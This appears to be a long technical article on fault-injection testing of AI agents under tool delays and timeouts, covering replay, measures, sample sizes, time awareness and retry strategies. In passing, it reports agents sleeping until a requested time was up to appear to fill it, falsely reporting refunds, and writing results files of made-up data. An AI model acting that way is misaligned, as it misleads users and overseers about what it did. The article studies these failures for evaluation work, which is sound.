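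Shortening every timeout is a compromise. It worked in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* because the model provider was a script that could answer instantly. A real model may be too slow for the shortened timeouts. A 2-second limit would have cut off more than half of the healthy model calls that Sreenivasa timed.

### Step 5: fix the seeds and pair the runs

A seed is a starting number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time. By reusing a seed, a tester can delay the same calls in both arms of a comparison. ContinuityBench uses a seed to write the whole schedule to a file, which both systems then read. MCP-Injector draws its faults during the run, so one extra tool call can change which later calls it disturbs.

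The seed for the faults doesn't control the model, which may respond differently to identical input. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites earlier research in which single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A three-point fall in score after an injected delay could easily be noise.

Woo and colleagues removed the noise with software that makes a model produce the same output whenever it gets the same input. They could then present one tool error in several ways at the same point in a conversation and attribute any difference in output to the presentation. But most deployed agents generate text with some randomness, which the experiment did not test.

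Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recorded 96 model responses in advance and used them in every configuration. The model could not react to a fault, so the experiment tested the software around the model and not the model's judgement.

Testers who study that judgement have to accept some variation, but they can reduce its effect by pairing each delayed run with an undelayed run of the same task. This prevents one arm from looking worse because it happened to get more hard tasks.

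### Recording and replaying tool responses

Tool responses can also vary between runs, for example when a stock level or search result changes. A tester can prevent this by recording the responses once and replaying them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay, as opposed to live replay, in which the agent works on real systems that may have changed. For a latency test, the tester can return the recorded response immediately in the control arm and 25 seconds late in the delay arm. Any difference between the arms then can't come from the text of the tool's response.

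Replay fails when the agent departs from the recording. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) returns the first recorded response to the first call of a tool, the second to the second call, and so on. If the agent retries once more than it did in the original run, no recorded response is left and the system stops with an error. This is a problem for latency tests, which need to observe extra retries. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce a recorded exception, which rules out replaying many timeouts, and its replay isn't reliable for steps that read a clock.

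Replay can also hide a bug. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, an agent mistook an order number for a refund amount. Replaying the refund tool's recorded response produced the same bad refund whether or not they had fixed the tool. They could see the fix work only when they ran the tool itself on the recorded request. Recorded responses are fine for the pure-delay arm, but arms with errors or hangs need a working copy of the tool in a sandbox.

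### Step 6: check the final state and choose the measures

An agent can tell a customer that a refund went through when it didn't, and the harness's log may not show whether it did. Xu therefore kept a separate record in the target system, the one that the agent was trying to change. In the refund example, the tester would count the refunds for that order in the payment company's test account. There should be exactly one, and zero or two is a failure even if the agent's answer sounds sensible.

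The tester also needs proof that each fault took place, because counting runs without one makes agents look more resilient than they are. In Xu's first experiment, the records didn't show whether a reply had been lost or only delayed, so Xu ran extra trials with explicit receipts. In MCP-Injector's main experiment, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs that were supposed to have them, sometimes because the agent never called a tool.

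Six measures cover most of what a delay can do:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of runs that leave the target system in the right state | A correct result can still be slow or expensive |
| Calls per task | All model and tool calls, including retries | The conversation doesn't show retries inside client libraries |
| Time to recovery | Time from the first fault to the next useful result | Runs that never recover need a separate count |
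| Tokens spent | Tokens in all model calls during the run | Waiting by itself costs no tokens |
| Duplicate actions | Actions that the target system carried out more than once | A count of zero may mean that nothing happened at all |
| Honest reporting | Share of answers that match the final state or admit that the outcome is unknown | A lucky guess can match too |

Single scores tend to hide these differences. AgentBreak adds 5 points when an agent retries and succeeds, subtracts 12 when it gives up after one failure, and subtracts 10 for a suspected loop. Under those rules, an agent could earn points for a retry that refunds a customer twice and would lose points for stopping to report a permanent fault.

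### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 90% of runs, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 80%. For two arms of independent runs, a standard approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The value *a* = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and *b* = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is

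*n* = 2.8² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1² = 196.

Together, the five arms would need 980 runs. Smaller effects need far more runs, and detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 per arm. ChaosLLM had 45 runs per fault. A comparison of that size would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about a quarter of the time, even if the runs were all independent.

Running each task both with and without the delay, and comparing the results in pairs, can lower the number of runs needed. Suppose the delay turns success into failure in 12% of pairs, and chance turns failure into success in 2%. The success rate then falls by 10 points, and about 108 pairs are enough to detect the drop. The pairs have to be independent, though. Running 25 tasks eight times each gives a good estimate for those 25 tasks, but much less information about other tasks than running 200 different tasks once each.

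### Tools for injecting delays

| Tool | Boundary | Timing faults | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| llmmas-otel | Model calls, tool calls, messages between agents | A set delay, an immediate timeout error, a dropped message | Rules that pick out a phase, agent or message channel |
| AgentBreak | Model API and MCP tools | A random delay within a chosen range | Random with a set probability, among other modes |
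| MCP-Injector | MCP tools | A 30-second delay in its main experiment, a hang | Transient, intermittent or permanent |
| ChaosLLM | Individual tools | A delay, a hang | The whole run in its published test |
| *EffGen* | Inside the agent framework | A slow response, a network timeout | Seeded rules |
| AWS Fault Injection Service | Infrastructure, including the network | Added network latency | Set for each experiment |

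AgentChaos is not in the table because, according to *When Messages Go Wrong*, it mainly alters the model API's responses. MCP-Injector comes closest to testing the three conditions on tool calls. It can produce delays and hangs, and the agent's own time limits then produce the timeout errors.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends using AWS Fault Injection Service to simulate network latency, and running separate tests of the agent's behavior. The guidance also covers delays that no network tool can produce, such as a handoff between agents that times out or a manager who is slow to approve a request. Developers should turn each production incident into a new test and block any release that handles failures worse than the previous release did.

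Such a release gate is useful only if the agent takes part in the test. In AgentBreak's example for automatic checks, a simple script sends ten requests to a mock model, and a score below 60 stops the release. According to AgentBreak's documentation, this kind of script can confirm that the faults occur but can't evaluate the agent, because the agent isn't part of the test.

### Safeguards in live systems

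The 2017 paper on chaos engineering argues for experiments in production, because a test copy never behaves exactly like the real system. But Netflix's engineers first ran each new program in a test environment until it caused no visible harm, and only then let services opt in to live trials.

As further safeguards, ChAP ran experiments only on weekdays between 9am and 5pm, when engineers were at work. All experiments together could affect at most 5% of traffic in any region, and none could run while Netflix was moving traffic away from a region in trouble. The platform automatically stopped an experiment if too many customers had problems. Netflix's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the team built a separate feed that was only seconds behind. Error counts were so noisy that the engineers had to raise the stopping threshold considerably.

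AWS lets developers choose between a shared staging environment, which catches new faults sooner, and a dedicated one, which limits the damage. The case for a dedicated environment is stronger for agents that can spend money or delete files than it was for video streaming, because a viewer can restart a failed stream, but a duplicate payment or a deleted file may be hard to reverse. Chawla and Koul likewise advise using a sandbox whenever a replay runs a destructive tool live.

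*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs. During a replay, a tool call that isn't in the recording can run live only if the operator has permitted its type. Reading, writing and affecting outside systems each have a separate permission. Every MCP call counts as unknown and needs a permission of its own.

Hangs, lost replies and anything involving payments are best tested in the sandbox, with live tests limited to short delays on tools that only read data. Even those live tests need a cap on retries and spending, and an off switch that works when the agent is stuck. The tester should add the delay on the agent's side of the connection so that other customers of the service don't wait.

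## What agents know about elapsed time

A model learns of a delay only from text, so an agent's knowledge of elapsed time depends on what the harness and tools provide. The harness can add timestamps or offer a timer as a tool, and some tools report their running time in their output.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that a model knowing its own speed could in principle estimate how long it has been writing from the number of tokens it has produced. This method can't measure a wait, because the model produces no tokens while waiting.

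After a wait, the model can estimate how much time has passed only from the new input, and the length of that input is a poor clue. A user can paste a long document in a second or spend ten minutes on one line. A payment tool can likewise return "Refund confirmed" after one second or after 40.

Models make some use of text length to judge elapsed time. Wang and colleagues showed six open models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate, telling them that both came from the same model at a constant speed. With no other clue, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time. When the researchers added timestamps that contradicted the lengths, QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, followed the timestamps and was right 99% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was right only 27% of the time. A latency spike adds time without adding text, so a model that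 judges time by length will miss it.

### Fewer rounds in the same time

A slow tool can still harm an agent that doesn't notice it, because most runs have a limited amount of time. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time of a run as

total time = sum of generation times + sum of tool times,

with one generation and one tool call in each round. If every round takes about the same time, a budget of *B* seconds allows about

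*N* = *B* / (*g* + *d*)

rounds, where *g* is the generation time per round and *d* is the tool's latency. When the tool is much slower than the model, *g* hardly matters and *N* is roughly *B* / *d*.

In a hypothetical example with a 300-second budget, a small model needs 3 seconds of generation per round and a large one needs 10.

| Generation time per round | Complete rounds with a 2-second tool | Complete rounds with a 50-second tool |
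|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 60 | 5 |
| 10 seconds | 25 | 5 |

The shortcut *B* / *d* gives 6 rounds for the slow tool, which is close. For the fast tool it gives 150, which is far too many because generation takes up most of each round.

A spike in the middle of a run is worse than a tool that was slow from the start. Suppose the small model has completed 30 rounds in 150 seconds when the tool's latency jumps from 2 seconds to 50. It now has time for only two more rounds instead of 30. If the last ten rounds were reserved for checking its work, the check won't happen, and without a clock the model gets no signal to check earlier.

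The table also suggests that a fast, weaker model should lose its advantage as tools slow down. Ma and colleagues tested this with six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the text adventure games Zork1, Advent, Enchanter and Detective. All six had the same preliminary training and computing resources. The researchers set the latency of each game action to zero or to about 2, 10 or 50 seconds.

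With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model got the highest score on Detective, ahead of the 14-billion and 32-billion models. The 32-billion model had no significant advantage on the other three games either, but it led on all four when the delay was about 50 seconds. The three smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters, were faster but did worse than the larger ones at every delay.

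This reversal can happen without any model noticing the delay, because when every model gets about the same number of moves, the one that makes better moves wins. The 8-billion-parameter model's lead comes from one game and one range of budgets, so it's weak evidence that mid-sized models are best for fast tools in general. But the experiment suggests that switching to a smaller, faster model is a poor way to compensate for a very slow tool.

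The lost rounds matter more in some tasks than in others. Extra time clearly raised scores in the games, where a player has to explore. It made little difference in four machine-learning tasks, where the first few attempts at writing code often determined the final result.

### Stated time limits and training on time

An agent that knows its time limit could plan for it. Timely-Eval, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, tests this with games, machine-learning tasks and reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, they measured how long each model took with no limit, then set limits at multiples of that time. They told the model its limit in seconds and gave it a timer tool that reported the elapsed time.

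The hardest setting gave each model three quarters of its usual time. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the five general-purpose models in the comparison finished 30% to 33% of their answers on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the timer on every AIME question but finished only a third of them on time. On MATH, an easier set, GPT-5.1 called the timer on 8% of questions and finished 34% on time.

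The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B in two stages to do better. The first stage used worked examples, including a million solutions from a larger model that had a timer and a range of time budgets. The second used Timely-RL, a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that receive high rewards. A late answer received no reward, even if it was correct. An on-time, properly formatted answer received a fixed reward, and a correct one received more, with a bonus that grew with the share of the time used. The researchers also scaled the reported generation time up or down to imitate faster and slower computers, so the model couldn't rely on memorizing its own speed.

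Here are the shares of answers that finished within three quarters of the usual time:

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Worked examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| Worked examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Worked examples, then Timely-RL | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. Timely-RL added 7 points on AIME, 4 on GPQA Diamond and nothing on MATH. Reinforcement learning without a time limit reversed some of the gain from the examples, which suggests that ordinary training for correct answers can make a model worse at finishing on time.

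Finishing on time doesn't guarantee a correct answer. With both stages of training, the on-time rate on AIME rose by 23 points but accuracy under the same limit rose by only 7, perhaps because hard problems need more time. On MATH, most on-time answers were also correct.

*Engagement Process* (2026) tested models under limits on the length of their solutions. One model got 79% of questions right, but only 28% when answers also had to fit within 1,000 tokens. Another got 78% right, but only 4% within the limit. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rate the two models as almost equal. A token limit can't capture tool delays, so these results don't cover them.

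### Estimating and controlling running time

To plan around a deadline, an agent also needs to estimate how long its next step will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to guess too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

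The models were also poor at judging which of two tasks would take longer. On 26 pairs chosen to defeat simple rules of thumb, they were right 46% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. In 11 of these pairs, the task that looked harder was actually faster, and GPT-5 got only two of them right. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with GPT-5 judging duration by apparent difficulty.

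Estimates made after a task were not much more accurate than those made before it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. In a smaller test with six multi-step tasks and real tools, it estimated 30 seconds for runs that had lasted ten minutes.

These models are now fairly old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer ones: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Its 222 tasks come from 18 sources and include questions, programming, computer use and automated research. Each agent had to forecast its running time, estimate afterwards how long it had taken, and work for a requested period ranging from a minute to 60 hours. In the table, a typical error of 2× means that the agent was typically off by a factor of two in either direction.

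| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in forecasting its own running time | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical error afterwards, with time cues removed | About 2.6× | 5.4× | About 2.6× |
| Typical error when asked to work for a set time | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |

The estimates made afterwards were far better when the agents could see the ordinary record of the run, with a typical error of 1.07× for Sol. The record contained many time cues, such as test programs that print how many seconds they took and files with the time of their last change. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these cues from the records of 23 tasks, Sol's error grew fivefold, so the good estimates came largely from reading the cues. Most of the extra error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions.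 Without those questions, their errors were 1.7× and 1.4×.

Every agent could check a clock while it worked, but the agents used it very differently. Fable worked too long 79% of the time when asked for the shortest period on each task, and stopped early 89% of the time when asked for the longest. In one run with a 75-second request, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. When Fable ran in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, Astra's running time still followed the request much more closely than Fable's, so the difference came mainly from the model, not the harness.

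An agent that stops at the requested time may have been idle for part of the period. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest period as for the shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times as long.

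AgentTime did not add delays to tools, so it can't show whether Astra would still finish on time if a database became slow. A test of that would have to measure more than total running time, because a ten-minute delay might not change the running time of an agent that would otherwise have slept for the last ten minutes.

### Stale information, with and without timestamps

Earlier results can also go out of date during a long wait. Suppose the customer wants to exchange the shoes, and the agent finds one pair left in the right size. It then waits ten minutes for the payment system. Someone else may have bought the pair by then, but the stock record is still in the conversation and looks as current as everything else.

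Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* using TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, ranging from published regulations, which rarely change, to stock markets. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before that question. The gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for a stock market, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for regulations.

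At least five people judged whether each version called for a direct answer or a new tool call. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people had a clear preference. They scored each model by averaging two rates: how often it called the tool when people preferred a new call, and how often it answered directly when people preferred a direct answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, as expected when models could not see the only difference between versions. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, so timestamps alone did not solve the problem.

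To test whether the models had trouble subtracting one timestamp from another, Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time outright, for example "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with timestamps, and the few that improved gained only 1 to 4 points.

The problem seems to be that the models rarely used the timestamps. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Qwen3 models mentioned one. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, including when people thought a new call was pointless. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may have been using the number of turns to estimate how old the information was.

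A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples substantially improved advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but not most others. Training on the human preferences greatly improved five small open models, even in settings excluded from the training data.

TicToc measures whether agents agree with people, not whether an old result had become wrong. Its time gaps come before a user's message, not during a tool call. More recent models may do better, and Astra's results in AgentTime show that at least one can act on a clock fairly well. But Fable also had a clock, and so did DeepSeek-V3.2 when it missed two thirds of its AIME deadlines. A timestamp lets an agent report how long something took, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will act on that information.

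Some designs therefore do more than display the time. The harness in the *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) sets a time budget for each task and shows the model the elapsed and remaining time at every turn. It also sends an instruction when the model should move from exploring to implementing, and then to checking, so the timing is not left to the model. For example, if the first phase ends after 30% of the budget, the harness allows another 5% before sending the instruction so that the agent can finish a step. *ChronoState* (2026) proposes feeding the elapsed time to the model through a hidden numerical channel instead of the visible text, but it tests this on isolated decisions, not in a full agent loop.

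### Lost time or a changed choice

A delay can affect an agent in two ways. It leaves time for fewer steps, even if the agent doesn't know about the delay, and it can change the agent's next choice if the agent learns that it is late. The game experiment in Timely Machine is mostly evidence about the first effect.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) comes closer to isolating the second. Pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. For each message, the software deducted the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute, so a typical 93-word message used about 37 seconds. Both agents were told this rule and the total time. In half of the negotiations, they were also told the remaining time at every turn.

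With GPT-5.1 playing both sides, the agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and in 97 of 300 with it. They exchanged about seven messages in both conditions and made offers of nearly the same value. But knowing how little time was left made them more willing to accept an offer. With the countdown, the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were more than six times as high.

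When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time, the agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, even with only five messages. Their failures under a time limit therefore weren't due to poor negotiating skill. They could easily count turns but had trouble keeping track of seconds, and about two thirds of the timed negotiations failed even with the countdown.

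The wording also mattered in follow-up tests, where phrases that conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than an exact number of seconds. Repeating the original time limit at every turn did not reliably help, so the countdown probably did more than remind agents that a deadline existed. Telling agents to keep track of the time themselves helped some models and hurt others.

A latency test could separate the two effects by varying the real delay and the reported delay independently. In the shoe example, the harness would label every order lookup with the time it supposedly took:

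| Real time | Reported time | What differs from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 seconds | Nothing |
| 40 seconds | 2 seconds | The agent loses time without knowing it |
| 2 seconds | 40 seconds | The agent believes the tool is slow but loses no time |
| 40 seconds | 40 seconds | The agent loses time and knows it |

If the agent in the third row switches to another tool or skips a check, the cause is the false label it read, not a shortage of time. The tester has to hide every other clock, including log timestamps and the system clock, because one accurate reading could expose the label as false. A timeout error would also spoil the comparison, since it shows that the call failed as well as that it was slow.

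## Retrying, switching tools or stopping

A model that receives a timeout error has five main options. The best one depends on whether the fault will clear soon and whether repeating the call is safe.

| Next action | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same call | The fault will probably clear soon, and a repeat does no harm | If the fault is permanent, each repeat wastes another full wait |
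| Change the call | The request was too large to finish within the limit | The size may not have been the cause |
| Use another tool | The fault will probably last, and another tool can do the same job | The substitute may return older or less suitable data |
| Ask the user | The choice depends on what the user wants, such as whether the task can wait | Nobody may be there to answer |
| Stop and report the problem | No other option is both safe and likely to work | The fault might have cleared a moment later |

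The agent can retry the shop's order lookup after a timeout, because reading an order twice changes nothing. If the refund times out, the agent should check whether it went through before trying again.

Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the fault will last. Suppose that 80% of a service's timeouts come from transient faults and the rest from outages that outlast the run. Suppose also that each retry during a transient fault has a 60% chance of success. After *k* failed retries, the probability that the fault is transient is

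0.8 × 0.4ᵏ / (0.8 × 0.4ᵏ + 0.2).

Multiplying this by 0.6 gives the chance that the next retry will work, which is 48% after the first timeout, 37% after one failed retry and 23% after two. Many client libraries retry twice before they raise an error, so one timeout reported to the model may represent three. In that case, the next retry has a 23% chance of working, although a single timeout would suggest 48%.

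### Models that rarely retry

Woo and colleagues tested how models respond to different kinds of error. The right response to a transient error, such as a dropped connection, was to repeat the call. A fixable error, such as an empty field, required correcting the call, and an unrecoverable one, such as a refused permission, required stopping and telling the user. They tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on each kind of error in 60 scenarios. The tools only read data, such as flight times or the location of a parcel, so repeating a call was always safe.

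When the error arrived as an ordinary tool result, the models responded as follows:

| Model | Repeated the call after a transient error | Stopped after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 2% |

Five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B repeated it much more often, but it also kept calling tools after almost every error that no retry could fix. None of the six reliably chose a response that suited the error. The researchers later added two models with 32 billion parameters, which still repeated the call only 32% and 42% of the time.

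### The same error in five forms

Woo and colleagues also changed how the error reached the model while keeping its text the same. Across two studies and 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, they compared five forms:

| Form | Failed call and its result | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Stay in the conversation | None |
| Advice in the tool result | Stay in the conversation | One sentence of advice after the error |
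| Rewritten request | Disappear | A note about the failure, with the advice, usually at the end of the user's request |
| New message, history kept | Stay in the conversation | The same note and advice, in a new user message |
| New message, history removed | Disappear | The same note and advice, in a new user message |

The advice included the right action. After a transient error, for example, the model read that the failure was temporary and that the same call should succeed on a retry. The scores with advice therefore measure whether a model followed an instruction, not whether it could diagnose the fault.

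Even with the advice in the tool result, Qwen3-8B repeated the call only 8% of the time and Gemma 4 12B only 23%, while the two newest Qwen models almost always did. With the rewritten request, all six models in the first study repeated the call every time.

Moving the error into the user's request without any advice also raised the retry rate to between 95% and 100%. But after unrecoverable errors, Qwen2.5-7B stopped only 30% of the time and Qwen3-8B 60%, down from 100% for both. The move seems to have made these two models more likely to call tools in general, not better at recognizing which errors were temporary.

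The rewritten request also failed badly with Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after an unrecoverable error, and in 55 of 60 cases it kept calling the same tool until the five-turn limit. Adding an explicit order not to call any tool again made no difference. The model stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it.

The second study confirmed this with a larger model. Without any intervention, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. Rewriting the request reduced this to 2%, while adding a new message and keeping the history raised it to 100%.

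Across all models and errors, the new message with the history kept beat the rewritten request by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Without the Llama models, the difference was almost zero. But with the new message, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call after only 82% of transient errors, compared with 100% for the rewritten request. A harness builder therefore can't assume that the best form for one model will suit another.

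The scenarios were short and artificial, so Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. In the original form, the two models they tested chose the right action about 21% and 23% of the time. With the new message and the history kept, they did so 56% and 58% of the time. The models still chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases, even though they had been given the right answer.

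### Models that repeat calls

The opposite mistake is to keep calling a tool that won't work. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, looked for this in a test called Loud/Quiet. Six models, three with extended reasoning and three without, attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as managing files, booking travel and trading shares. In most runs, one call went wrong: it timed out, the tool disappeared, a parameter had a new name, or the tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

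After a timeout, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 21.4% of runs. The rate was highest, at 22.2%, after tools returned wrong values with no error message.

Few of these runs were endless loops. The agents usually changed something between calls, and they made three or more identical calls in only 1.1% of the timeout runs. Kraishan did not count repeated calls in runs without a fault, so some of the 21.4% may be ordinary work, such as reading several files by calling the same tool several times in a row.

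A single timeout did little lasting harm. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, which is within normal variation. A run with a missing tool matched a fault-free run only 39.9% of the time.

The timeout affected only one call, so repeating it unchanged was a good response. Across all the faults, reasoning models changed their next action about 10 percentage points more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they recovered no more often. Because the tool worked again on the next call, Loud/Quiet can't show how long an agent would keep trying a service that stays down.

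### Transient and permanent failures

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes faults that never clear. Its 400 tasks use simulated tools, for example to find a share price and convert it into euros. A quarter of the tasks have only one possible route. A chosen tool fails only on its first call in the transient condition, and on every call in the permanent condition.

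An agent counted as recovering if it retried after a transient fault, found another route, or stopped when no route was left. Averaged over nine models, agents recovered from 81% of visible transient faults but only 38% of visible permanent ones. Both figures come from runs in which the prompt warned that tools might fail and described ways to recover.

The warning helped with both kinds of fault, as the share of successful runs shows for four of the models:

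| Model | No fault | Transient, no warning | Transient, with warning | Permanent, no warning | Permanent, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 76% | 27% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 60% | 65% | 30% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68% | 71% | 35% | 47% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 37% | 44% | 23% | 25% |

A transient fault barely affected DeepSeek-V4-Pro's performance, even without the warning, so not all models share the reluctance to retry that Woo and colleagues found in small models. Permanent faults were much harder for all four models.

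The gap makes sense because a transient fault needs only one more call, while a permanent one requires the agent to give up on the tool and find a substitute or recognize that none exists. The error message may not help the agent tell which kind of fault it faces, since ToolMaze can return the same code, such as a 404, for both. Across all fault types, agents did best when one tool could directly replace another, and worse when there was no alternative or the new route involved several steps.

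Larger models may not solve this by themselves. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success on tasks without faults but only a 5-point rise in recovery. But six models with different training are too few to isolate the effect of size.

ToolMaze's averages for visible faults mix several kinds of error, so they don't give a recovery rate for timeouts alone. The simulated errors also return immediately, so a useless retry uses one of the agent's 25 allowed steps but adds no long wait. Recognizing a permanent fault early therefore helps more in practice than in the benchmark.

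### Whether advice helps with whole tasks

Following good advice on one call is useful only if it improves the rest of the run. To test this, Woo and colleagues modified an inference engine, the software that runs a model, to add the new message while keeping the history. The engine had to recognize and classify errors from their text and any error flags. They tried it on Loud/Quiet and on ToolMaze's simplest tasks, where no alternative route exists.

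| Test | Models | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, transient faults | 7–8 billion parameters | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| ToolMaze, permanent faults | 7–8 billion parameters | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| ToolMaze, transient faults | 32–70 billion parameters | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| ToolMaze, permanent faults | 32–70 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| Loud/Quiet, visible faults | 7–8 billion parameters | 80.2% | 79.1% |
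| Loud/Quiet, visible faults | 32–70 billion parameters | 77.4% | 77.9% |

ToolMaze scores, averaged over transient and permanent faults, rose by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. On Loud/Quiet, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

The scoring explains much of this contrast. A ToolMaze run with a transient fault can pass only if the model calls the failed tool again, and a run with a permanent fault passes if the model stops calling other tools. The advice recommends exactly these actions. Loud/Quiet instead compares the simulated system's final state, after many later steps, with the correct one. Kraishan's results show that a single timeout barely changes that state, so there was little damage for the advice to undo.

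Poor classification is a less likely explanation for the null result. Woo and colleagues also tested a client program that knew which fault they had injected and always gave the matching advice. It did no better than the engine on Loud/Quiet, but it beat the engine by 17 to 19 points on ToolMaze. There, the engine had given the right advice for only 30% of visible errors, the wrong advice for 4%, and none for the rest.

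In a small test with a real coding agent, two Qwen3 models each attempted six tasks that needed data from a service that always refused access. Without advice, the smaller model sent an average of 7.7 requests per run and the larger one 3.8. Together they reported the refusal in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 runs they wrote a results file that could only contain made-up data. With advice, they sent one request per run, reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no results files.

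The advice was less reliable when the service failed twice and then recovered. With it, the larger model completed all six tasks instead of three, but the smaller one completed two instead of three. With so few tasks, the smaller model's drop may be due to chance.

### Letting the harness choose

In all of these experiments, the model makes the final choice. A harness can instead handle the failure itself and return to the model only when it has a result or has run out of options. Some harnesses already do part of this. LangChain, for example, offers a component that retries failed tool calls. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that allows up to three retries, but it gives the model guidance after each failure, so the choice stays partly with the model. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of these retry tools.

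Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, designed a harness that matches its response to the type of failure:

1. It watches each action for signs of trouble, such as a timeout, an invalid argument or two sources that disagree.
2. It classifies the likely cause.
3. It picks a response for that cause. For a timeout, this means a retry with backoff, then an equivalent tool, then a new plan that avoids the tool.
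4. It checks the result and records what it did.

Separate budgets limit retries, tool substitutions, new plans, switches to a stronger model, time and cost. A failed attempt still counts against the budget. When no feasible option remains, the harness stops, hands the problem to a person, or returns a partial answer with a note on what is missing.

They compared this design with four simpler strategies on 100 simulated tasks. At each step that used a tool, they injected a fault with a probability between 0% and 50%. The last two columns below come from a separate test in which the strategies had the same number of recovery attempts.

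| Strategy | All runs | Runs with a timeout | One recovery attempt | Five recovery attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Imitation of a model's own reasoning loop | 94.1% | 55.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 62.9% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| New plan after every failure | 93.8% | 52.9% | 88.2% | 99.3% |
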